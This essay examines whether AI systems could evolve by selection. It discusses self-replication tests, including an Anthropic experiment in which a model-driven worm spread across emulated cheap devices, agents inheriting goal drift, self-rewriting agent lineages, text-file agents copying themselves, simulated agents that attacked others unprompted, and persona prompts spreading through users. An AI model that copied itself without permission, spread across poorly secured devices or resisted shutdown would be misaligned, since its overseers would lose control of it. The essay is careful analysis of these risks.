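Engineers could suppress mutation in digital replicators far more thoroughly than any organism does, because a computer can compare every copy with the original, however many generations have passed. A cell repairs its DNA largely by comparing the two strands, so once both contain an error, it has no master copy to check against. But in both cells and digital replicators, the mechanism that suppresses mutation can itself break, and the descendants of a replicator in which it breaks multiply more than the rest.

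### Systems that learn

A checksum protects stored code, but not what a system learns, remembers or is told after it is copied. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), Taylor and Dorin point out that a machine could copy its "brain state" directly into its offspring after a lifetime of learning, or design better offspring. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator less safe if it can learn or inherit memories.

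Leaving these abilities out can make a replicator much less useful. NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating machines, which Taylor and Dorin quote, concluded that any machine able to reproduce in "largely unstructured environments" would probably also need some ability to reprogram itself. Taylor and Dorin agree that designers cannot foresee every situation in the real world, and that it is easier to make a machine work there if it can learn or evolve. A factory robot with a steady supply of standard parts could more easily do without learning than a machine that had to find its own materials.

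AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, already show how one copy could pass learned differences to another. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls them "Lamarckian machines" because an agent can save a useful strategy or a user's preference, and a new agent started from the same configuration inherits it. The model's weights, and therefore their checksum, can stay the same.

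*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could pick up another's departure from its instructions in this way. Agents were told to maximise profit while managing a simulated investment fund, but received messages pressing them to favour the environment instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models hardly drifted. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini and were shown its record of messages and decisions. Two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, took on the drift and generally increased it. Across the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently.

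Newer models have replaced all of these, and the agents in the experiment did not copy themselves. The results show that a difference in behaviour can pass from one agent to another through text alone. They don't show that such differences last for many generations or affect how often an agent is copied, and selection would require both.

Checking memories is harder than checking code because memories are supposed to change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a stored preference, and how an agent can save a clumsy workaround and keep using it. It proposes measuring this drift by comparing the memory with a trusted record. That can work for facts and users' original requests, but no earlier record can show whether an agent's new strategy is a valuable lesson or the start of a harmful lineage.

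A system that writes its own successor creates variation on purpose, and checksums do not prevent this because the system can calculate a valid one for the new code. The new checksum can only confirm that later copies match the successor, not that the successor resembles its parent. People could insist on approving each new version, but they would have to judge what the changes would do, and they could not learn that by comparing files.

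Engineers can therefore make random mutation in stored code about as rare as their budget allows, provided that every copy is checked. To prevent all heritable differences, they would also have to start each copy with the same code and an empty memory, and prevent it from redesigning its successors. This is practical for a machine with a fixed task, but it would discard whatever earlier copies of an AI agent had learned, so the agent's users have a reason to allow heritable differences.

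## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

Modern AI systems are much larger and harder to copy than the replicators in laboratory soups. In controlled tests, some can now copy themselves using machines and access that researchers supply.

A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights, software that runs the model and acts on its output, and a machine with enough memory. To keep running, it also needs electricity, a network connection and often money. Copying the weights is no harder than copying any other large file, but they do nothing until a machine runs the model.

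A model's size limits which machines can run it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models, the most capable of their time, may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights. Even at four bits each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 30 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Models of that size have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor and shut them down. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have only a few billion parameters, and no company controls where they run.

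Researchers use the term autonomous replication and adaptation for the ability that worries them most. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe it as "a model deploying and propagating itself without human control". Adaptation here means that the system copes with obstacles nobody prepared it for. It does not mean evolutionary adaptation. (An agent might also spread as text, by starting more agents on a model that someone else runs, but the tests below involve copying a model.)

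### Tests from 2024 and 2025

Several international statements on AI safety treat self-replication without human help as a red line. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed it. The team connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a second copy of the model ended up running separately from the first. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10. In 2025 the team extended the test to 32 AI systems, and 11 of them succeeded.

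In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more reassuring conclusion with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. Its designers, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five frontier models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

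AISI reported that the models consistently did well at obtaining computing power but had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. One task tested whether an agent could deploy a copy of itself across a network, and whether that copy could do the same.

The Fudan and RepliBench results are compatible because they concern different abilities. The Fudan team supplied the weights and a machine that could run them, so its models needed only some of the abilities that RepliBench tested.

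AISI also cautioned that a model that can pass every component task might still fail to replicate from start to finish. Suppose the process has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If it cannot notice and fix its mistakes, it completes all ten in about 35 per cent of attempts.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The 2025 edition placed most models in the lowest of three risk zones and some reasoning models in the middle one. The 2026 edition added a scenario in which resources are scarce. Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested the whole replication process. Success rates rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'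 study finds*.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

In a study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether AI models could spread without a data centre. They cite earlier work in which AI agents copied model weights between machines in a cluster of powerful processors. They focused instead on household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are cheap and often poorly secured. They ran several experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

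| What the experiment tested | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model to run on various kinds of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Running a model on cheap devices | Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model | Reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials |
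| Setting up a model with the help of notes from earlier copies | Small models | Success rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent |

The hardware experiment is relevant to the main difference between an AI worm and an ordinary one. Whoever writes an ordinary worm has to prepare it for each kind of machine it will run on. A model that can work out how to run on an unfamiliar device could spread to machines that nobody had planned for.

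The TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, Gemma 4 would need about 13 gigabytes, so the researchers split it across the boxes. It generated 0.39 tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word) per second, so a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. The experiment showed that such hardware can run a fairly capable model, though very slowly.

In the network experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to imitate Android devices, and planted an AI worm on one of them. Its task was to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working AI model running on each. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the full sequence. Five trials give only a rough idea of how reliable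 GLM-5.2 is, since a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would still succeed in at least four out of five trials about 19 per cent of the time.

Zhou and Freeman acknowledged limits to this result, two of which appear in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the researchers regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices also could not run the model that controlled the worm, so the researchers kept it on a separate server. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

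They nevertheless expect a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if such models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. It also applies only to their simplified tests, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 there and still fail on devices with ordinary protection.

The smallest models are further from being able to copy themselves. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, about as much as one of the TV boxes, and let it control three household devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, but an agent that acts on things that don't exist is unlikely to complete a long series of steps that depend on each other.

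### Was it self-replication?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments had shown no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly instructed to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site *The Register* raised similar objections, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

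The instruction to spread does little to weaken the experiment as a test of ability, since anyone who wanted to release an AI worm would give it the same instruction. It does mean the experiment provides no evidence that a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

The missing password matters more, because a model that can copy itself onto an unprotected device may not be able to break into a protected one. However, many real devices are easy to break into. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that grew to more than two million, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Kimwolf is evidence that malicious software can take over such devices in huge numbers, but not that GLM-5.2 could do so.

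The separate server is the most serious problem. The model directing the worm's copying ran there because it was too large for the devices, so switching off the server would have stopped the spread. Yet Zhou and Freeman consider this kind of replicator dangerous largely because it would have no central point to shut off.

Kurtzer's claim of "no self-replication" still seems too strong. A virus counts as a replicator although it uses a cell's machinery, and by the same standard the worm replicated within the test network. But every suitable cell has the machinery a virus needs, whereas the worm depended on a single server that the researchers controlled. The study showed that a large model can direct the whole cycle and, separately, that a smaller one can run on cheap hardware. For the warning about household devices to hold, one model would have to do both.

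*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Self-copying programs have spread across networks since at least the 1980s. If a small model does close the gap, worms will for the first time be able to solve problems their authors did not foresee.

### How fast could it spread?

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become about two million after 21 doublings, or nine weeks, which is about the size of Kimwolf.

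Slow copying gives defenders more time. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, each one infects about 0.23 others per day, so the infection would shrink if owners and internet providers cleaned or disconnected devices within an average of less than 4.3 days of infection. Against a worm that doubled every hour, they would have an average of about 87 minutes. Stanciuc reports that the spread might also be conspicuous, because large files would move between devices that do not normally communicate, and internet providers could look for this traffic.

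Each copy of a model split among several devices would also have to keep all of those devices working together. Suppose a copy needs 15 devices, as Gemma 4 did in the experiment, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged on a given day. The copy would have about a 14 per cent chance each day of losing at least one device, and if it did, it would stop working unless it could find a replacement. At 15 devices per copy, two million devices would hold about 133,000 copies.

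AI replicators on household devices could be very numerous and hard to eradicate, but they would have little computing power between them. Stanciuc gives the researchers' estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf would match only about 40 H100 chips, or one chip per 50,000 devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

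### Copying without evolution

All these evaluations measured whether a system could copy itself or carry out part of the process. Selection also requires copies to differ in heritable ways that affect further copying, which the evaluations did not establish.

Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site. If every copy downloaded the same file, the weights would stay identical however many generations passed.

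The notes that small models left for later copies are a more likely source of heritable differences. These notes helped raise success at the setup task from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Such Lamarckian inheritance can happen without selection. If every lineage improved equally from 45 to 84 per cent, the Price equation would attribute the whole gain to the transmission term. The selection term would be zero because no lineage would leave more copies than another.

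Selection could begin if some lineages had better notes than others. A lineage grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. If setup is the only step that can fail, this takes more than 2.2 attempts per copy at a success rate of 45 per cent, and more than about 1.2 at 84 per cent. If copies typically had time for two attempts, lineages with the better notes would grow and those without them would die out. To test this, researchers would have to start lineages with different notes in the same network and follow them for many generations.

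## Is selection already acting on AI systems?

AI systems have copied their own weights in tests, but they already multiply in other ways. Developers copy and modify one another's models, some agents write their own successors, and people pass on texts that make a chatbot take on a particular character. Whether these processes amount to selection, and if so whether to breeding or to selection in the wild, depends on what the copies inherit and who decides which get copied.

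### Families of models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. Developers who need a model for a special purpose seldom build one from scratch, because it is cheaper to fine-tune a published model, which means training it a little further. They may then publish the result, which others can fine-tune in turn. People also publish quantized versions, which store the weights in fewer bits, and merges, which combine several models.

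Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used Hugging Face's records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. The original model has 18 direct offspring, and only two of those have offspring of their own. Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights as a starting point. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata (such as licence, languages and task) and model cards (longer written descriptions), rather than their weights. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

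Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, making siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose each offspring has a 15 per cent chance of changing some trait, and no two changes are alike. An offspring then matches its parent 85 per cent of the time, but two siblings match only when neither has changed, about 72 per cent of the time. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if many of them change in the same way. If a fraction m of the offspring do so and the rest stay the same, two siblings match with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is greater than 1 − m only when m is more than a half.

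Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these model families is fast and directed. Record-keeping may account for part of this finding, because a fine-tuned model's metadata can include a tag naming its parent. Siblings share that tag but their parent lacks it, which makes the siblings' metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's.

Some traits also changed in consistent directions. Licences differed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, mostly changing from restrictive or commercial licences towards more open ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Derivatives listed fewer languages, and the lists shifted towards English. Their model cards were on average about half as long as the parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards labelled as automatically generated.

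Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends are differences between parent models and their own offspring, so they belong to the Price equation's transmission term and could arise without selection. The same is true of the gains that small models made from earlier copies' notes in Anthropic's tests. To find selection, researchers would have to check whether models with open licences have more derivatives than models with restrictive ones.

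Some kind of selection very probably occurs, since a few models have a huge number of descendants and most have none, and developers have reasons for building on one model instead of another. Users also choose between models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face were of models made by supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of the answers they want. Another 7 per cent were of models that had been modified two or more times.

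Users and developers favour different models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A download is an exact copy, and its lineage ends if nobody modifies it or passes it on, so evolution over many generations depends more on which models developers build on.

Companies decide which of their closed models stay in service, but users can influence the decision. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back within days after a campaign by users, many of whom had grown attached to it, as Lopez recounts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). A model can stay in service longer because people are fond of it, whether or not its designers intended this. OpenAI still controlled the outcome, and later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite further protests.

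### Agents that rewrite their successors

AI agents design the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, unlike in fine-tuning, where human developers do. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

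Each agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The experiment began with one simple agent and an archive to hold its descendants. It then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score on programming tasks and falls with the number of offspring it already has.
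2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The selection program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it can do the basics.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

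The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the SWE-bench run, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

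Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with the original agent making all the changes, so that better agents could not help design their successors. Progress soon tapered off. In another version, each new agent had to build on the latest one, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that had scored below their parents. Ordinary selection might have eliminated them, but the archive kept them available.

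This is breeding, because the researchers wrote the selection rule and the agents could not edit it. Under the rule, each offspring lowers its parent's chance of having another. But the rule directly rewards reproductive ability in one way, because an agent that cannot edit code can have no offspring. The researchers chose that requirement because they wanted agents that could keep improving.

Later systems change parts of this arrangement. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole lineage is. The Hyperagents system lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. This gives agents more control over variation, but they would control selection only if they could also change the scores or the rule for choosing parents.

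The changes now reach a model's weights as well as the code around it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. The same method either failed to improve smaller models or made them worse.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration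 to AI assistance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, though each generation of AI shapes the next more as it does more of the work. A successor trained from scratch is not a copy of the model that helped build it, but it might still inherit some of that model's tendencies, for example through training material the older model wrote. Figures on how much code AI writes don't measure this inheritance. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so there are few lineages, and chance and business decisions can easily outweigh a small heritable advantage.

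### Agents made of text

Language models are large, but the data that distinguishes one agent from another can be very small. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, free software that became popular early in 2026. A few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, define each agent's personality and instructions. Whatever language model the agent connects to, usually one on a company's servers, does the thinking. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw inserts some of the files into the model's prompt at every turn, and that one of these tells the agent to read the others.

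An agent of this kind can reproduce without copying a model. It has to obtain a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start the new agent. In the post's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself, and it does so while she sleeps, using her account with a hosting company. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would take a fraction of a second to send, compared with about nine days for a terabyte of model weights.

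Such agents could meet all the conditions for selection. Copies inherit any edits an agent has made to its files, and some edits, such as a new instruction to make a copy every week, would directly affect reproduction. Most small changes to the text would leave the agent working, because a language model can follow instructions worded in many ways. The main complication is that agents can borrow pieces of one another's files, which would make lineages less distinct.

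The post's author thought that models at the time could easily copy the files and start the software. People had made 51,000 versions of OpenClaw's code by March 2026, but the post presents a population of agents that spreads without owners as a future threat and does not document one. The post was prompted partly by Moltbunker, a project that advertised hosting for agents outside anyone's control. The author thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam.

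These agents would also have to obtain computing power, which the random programs in BFF were given. Free hosting exists, but an agent would eventually need money, and some might earn it by doing odd jobs or running scams. The companies that supply servers, models and payment services could each cut an agent off. Model providers were in the strongest position to do this in March 2026, when only the most advanced models could run an agent for long. Their position is weaker now that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has directed a whole copying cycle in Anthropic's tests.

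### Would agents reproduce without being told to?

BobClaw copied itself because Alice told it to, and Anthropic's worm also had instructions to spread. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested what agents would do without such instructions. They put the agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food.

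The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares where energy sources regrew. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and it died when it ran out. Depending on the experiment, agents could also share energy or kill others and take theirs. The prompts described the world and the available actions but contained no instruction to survive or reproduce.

One experiment tested reproduction in a world with plenty of energy, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and could not share or attack. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, with very few deaths. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the necessary 150 units of energy, while a minority saved up much more first.

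Other experiments put agents in danger. In one, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only 33.3 per cent of trials when it led through deadly poison. Three of the eight models complied every time, even when the route was poisoned. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

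Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on vast amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. A simpler explanation for the reproduction result is that a model given a short list of actions that includes "reproduce" will sometimes choose it. Either way, the experiment shows that an agent may copy itself unprompted if copying is an obvious option. It is weaker evidence about how agents would behave on real computers, where they would have to think of copying themselves and then carry out many steps.

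The experiment also does not show selection. All the agents in the growing population had the same model and starting prompt, so the differences in when they reproduced are not evidence of heritable variation. In the runs that allowed sharing and attacks, GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and seldom shared, while GPT-4o shared a great deal. Researchers could test for selection by putting both models in one world and giving each offspring its parent's model. The model would then be a heritable trait, and they could see which type spread.

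### Personas that people pass on

Some text already spreads with human help. In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name and personality. Lopez read hundreds of these accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. Lopez called the personas, or characters, that the chatbots adopted "Spiral Personas" because they wrote so often about spirals.

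Users posted manifestos that the personas had written, and set up online communities for them. They also shared "seeds", which are short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are fuller records meant to restore a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer ChatGPT model, and about half the time they produced a persona of the right general kind.

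Lopez found almost no such cases from before January 2025, a surge at the beginning of April, and a decline from August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The great majority of cases had started with that model. These are observations, but the search could find only people who posted. Nobody knows how many similar personas never led their users to post, so the cases can't be used to compare how fast different personas spread.

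Lopez goes further and infers that the personas persuade users to serve the personas' interests. She calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs, though she thinks this behaviour most likely emerged without a deliberate plan. One commenter objected that people who believe they have met a conscious being in trouble have ordinary, even generous, reasons to post on its behalf, and that the parasite comparison leaves those beliefs out. Another replied that variants which claim to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. The two points are compatible, since such a claim can help a text spread only because of what readers believe and feel about it.

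In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator is the pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads at its users' expense. A cycle of replication would be complete if a seed text produced a persona and that persona wrote another seed for its user to post.

It is much less clear that the new seed inherits anything from the old one. GPT-4o often produced these personas without a seed, and Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases. Some users were upset to find that others had the same insights they had thought were private. If the same model keeps producing the same themes, the personas will look alike even if none descends from another. To test for inheritance, researchers could start many conversations from different seeds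 and check whether each resulting seed resembles its parent more than it resembles the other seeds.

Douglas predicted that if selection was strong, distinct strains of personas would appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. Douglas would count it as evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, but warned that there might be too few generations for strains to separate if few people were affected and each generation took days or weeks.

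### Breeding or selection in the wild?

| Population | Who decides what is copied | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | Developers and users | That particular heritable traits lead to more derivatives |
| Darwin Gödel Machine agents | A rule written by researchers | That the agents could change the rule in their own favour |
| Companies' successive models | Company staff | How much a new model inherits from the one that helped to build it |
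| Text-file agents | Mostly their owners | That a population can sustain itself without owners |
| Spiral Personas | Many separate users | That different seeds breed true and spread at different rates |

The first three cases are examples of breeding. On Hugging Face, thousands of breeders choose for their own purposes, so the population can change in ways none of them intended, and people disagree about what such breeding will produce in the long run. The personas come closest to selection in the wild. Each user decides whether to repost a text, but nobody chooses among the texts to shape the population as a whole, just as nobody breeds chain letters. Even so, the personas depended heavily on one model that a single company could switch off. Text-file agents would be a clearer case if they could pay for their own servers and copy themselves without permission.

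Hugging Face is the easiest place to look for the missing evidence, because it already records many models' parents, traits and numbers of offspring. Researchers could use these records to calculate the selection term of the Price equation for each trait. They would then have to separate the trait's effect from the effect of the developer's fame, since a well-known company's model may attract hundreds of derivatives whatever its traits. They could do this by comparing models that the same company released at about the same time. For agents and personas, researchers would first have to record which text was derived from which, and how many times each was copied.

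## Will competition favour AI systems that serve their own spread?

Developers and users already choose which AI systems to copy, modify and keep in service. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans, because competition will push people to choose systems that look after themselves. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people can breed AI to be docile, as they have bred dogs. The debate has since continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where it is largely about how easily such breeding could give way to natural selection.

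### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems vary, because people want them for different purposes.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers customise old models, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals.
3. Some systems spread further than others, because more people adopt or imitate them.
4. Companies and armed forces that refuse to use the most effective systems lose ground to those that do, so nobody can easily stop the process.
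5. Selection tends to produce selfish traits.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. The first three steps of his argument are a loose form of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks counts even a company's imitation of a rival's model as heredity, because the Price equation requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next.

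To illustrate the fourth step, he imagines companies that give their agents different rules. Careful companies tell their agents never to break the law, while careless ones tell theirs not to get caught. The careless companies' agents can do everything the others can, and can also break the law when it pays. These companies earn more, so others copy them. Companies whose agents have gone months without a mistake also stop checking their work, because checking costs money. Lawless and unsupervised agents become common even though nobody in the story wants them. This outcome depends on lawbreaking being profitable on average, which good enforcement could prevent.

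Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and its moves were much harder to explain. Developers of large language models then discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. But a system can be opaque without being selfish, so the fifth step needs separate support.

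Hendrycks takes that support from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers readier to mate. A gene for sparing such cubs would soon become rare, even though no lion is trying to maximise its descendants. Similarly, suppose a company has one AI system that is easy to switch off and another so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the second, whether or not it wants to survive. Systems that only appear useful, or that gain influence over their users, could spread for similar reasons.

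Hendrycks considers whether the causes that lead animals to help one another could also make AI systems kind to people. Animals may help their relatives, those who can repay them, those who can damage their reputation, or members of their own group when it competes with others. He argues that none of these causes would protect humans from far more capable AI systems, because people would have little to offer in return and no kinship with the systems, and groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete mixed ones. The same causes might lead AI systems to favour one another at people's expense. This part of the argument applies only once AI systems no longer need people to supply their chips and electricity.

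His definition of selfishness is also very broad, covering behaviour that helps a system's information spread, often at the expense of others. He writes that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. By that standard a successful washing machine might be selfish too, and successful AI systems will be selfish almost by definition. The frightening conclusion requires a narrower meaning, in which systems preserve and multiply themselves against their owners' wishes.

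### Selection by people

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the first three steps of his argument, it covers any process that meets the conditions, including breeding, while in the fifth it means the blind selection that produced animals such as lions and liver flukes. Hendrycks noted that biologists consider the difference between natural and artificial selection to have little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that both meet the conditions, but argue that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

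Dogs are their main example. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or refused to breed them, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. The dogs varied, passed on their traits and reproduced at different rates, so this was selection in the full sense, and it produced the opposite of selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich place AI some way from the paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution on Godfrey-Smith's scales. Developers borrow features from one another's systems, which mixes the lines of descent, and they can replace a whole design at once instead of changing it gradually. Most importantly, people with some foresight guide the process. Boudry and Friederich think human control over selection matters more than human control over variation, because a breeder can tame a population even if the variants arise at random.

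The philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat human control of reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems passed it easily at the time of writing. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be gravely dangerous.

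They also warn that domesticated populations can be dangerous. Breeders have produced aggressive dogs such as the American Bully XL, and an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill. They claim only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders select for, so competition alone is not enough to make AI systems selfish.

One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, web browsers, fits this view well. Users switched from Internet Explorer to browsers such as Google's Chrome because they found it slow and insecure, even though Microsoft prevented them from removing it and some websites required it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. On Hendrycks's account of what helps a system persist, being hard to remove should have protected Internet Explorer, but in this case users' preferences mattered more.

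### How good a breeder is the market?

Boudry and Friederich ask whether competition could breed selfish AI systems by accident, since nobody decides what a whole market will produce in the way a kennel owner can decide what the dogs should be like. In response, they point to aviation and nuclear power, two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, contrary to predictions that competing suppliers would cut corners.

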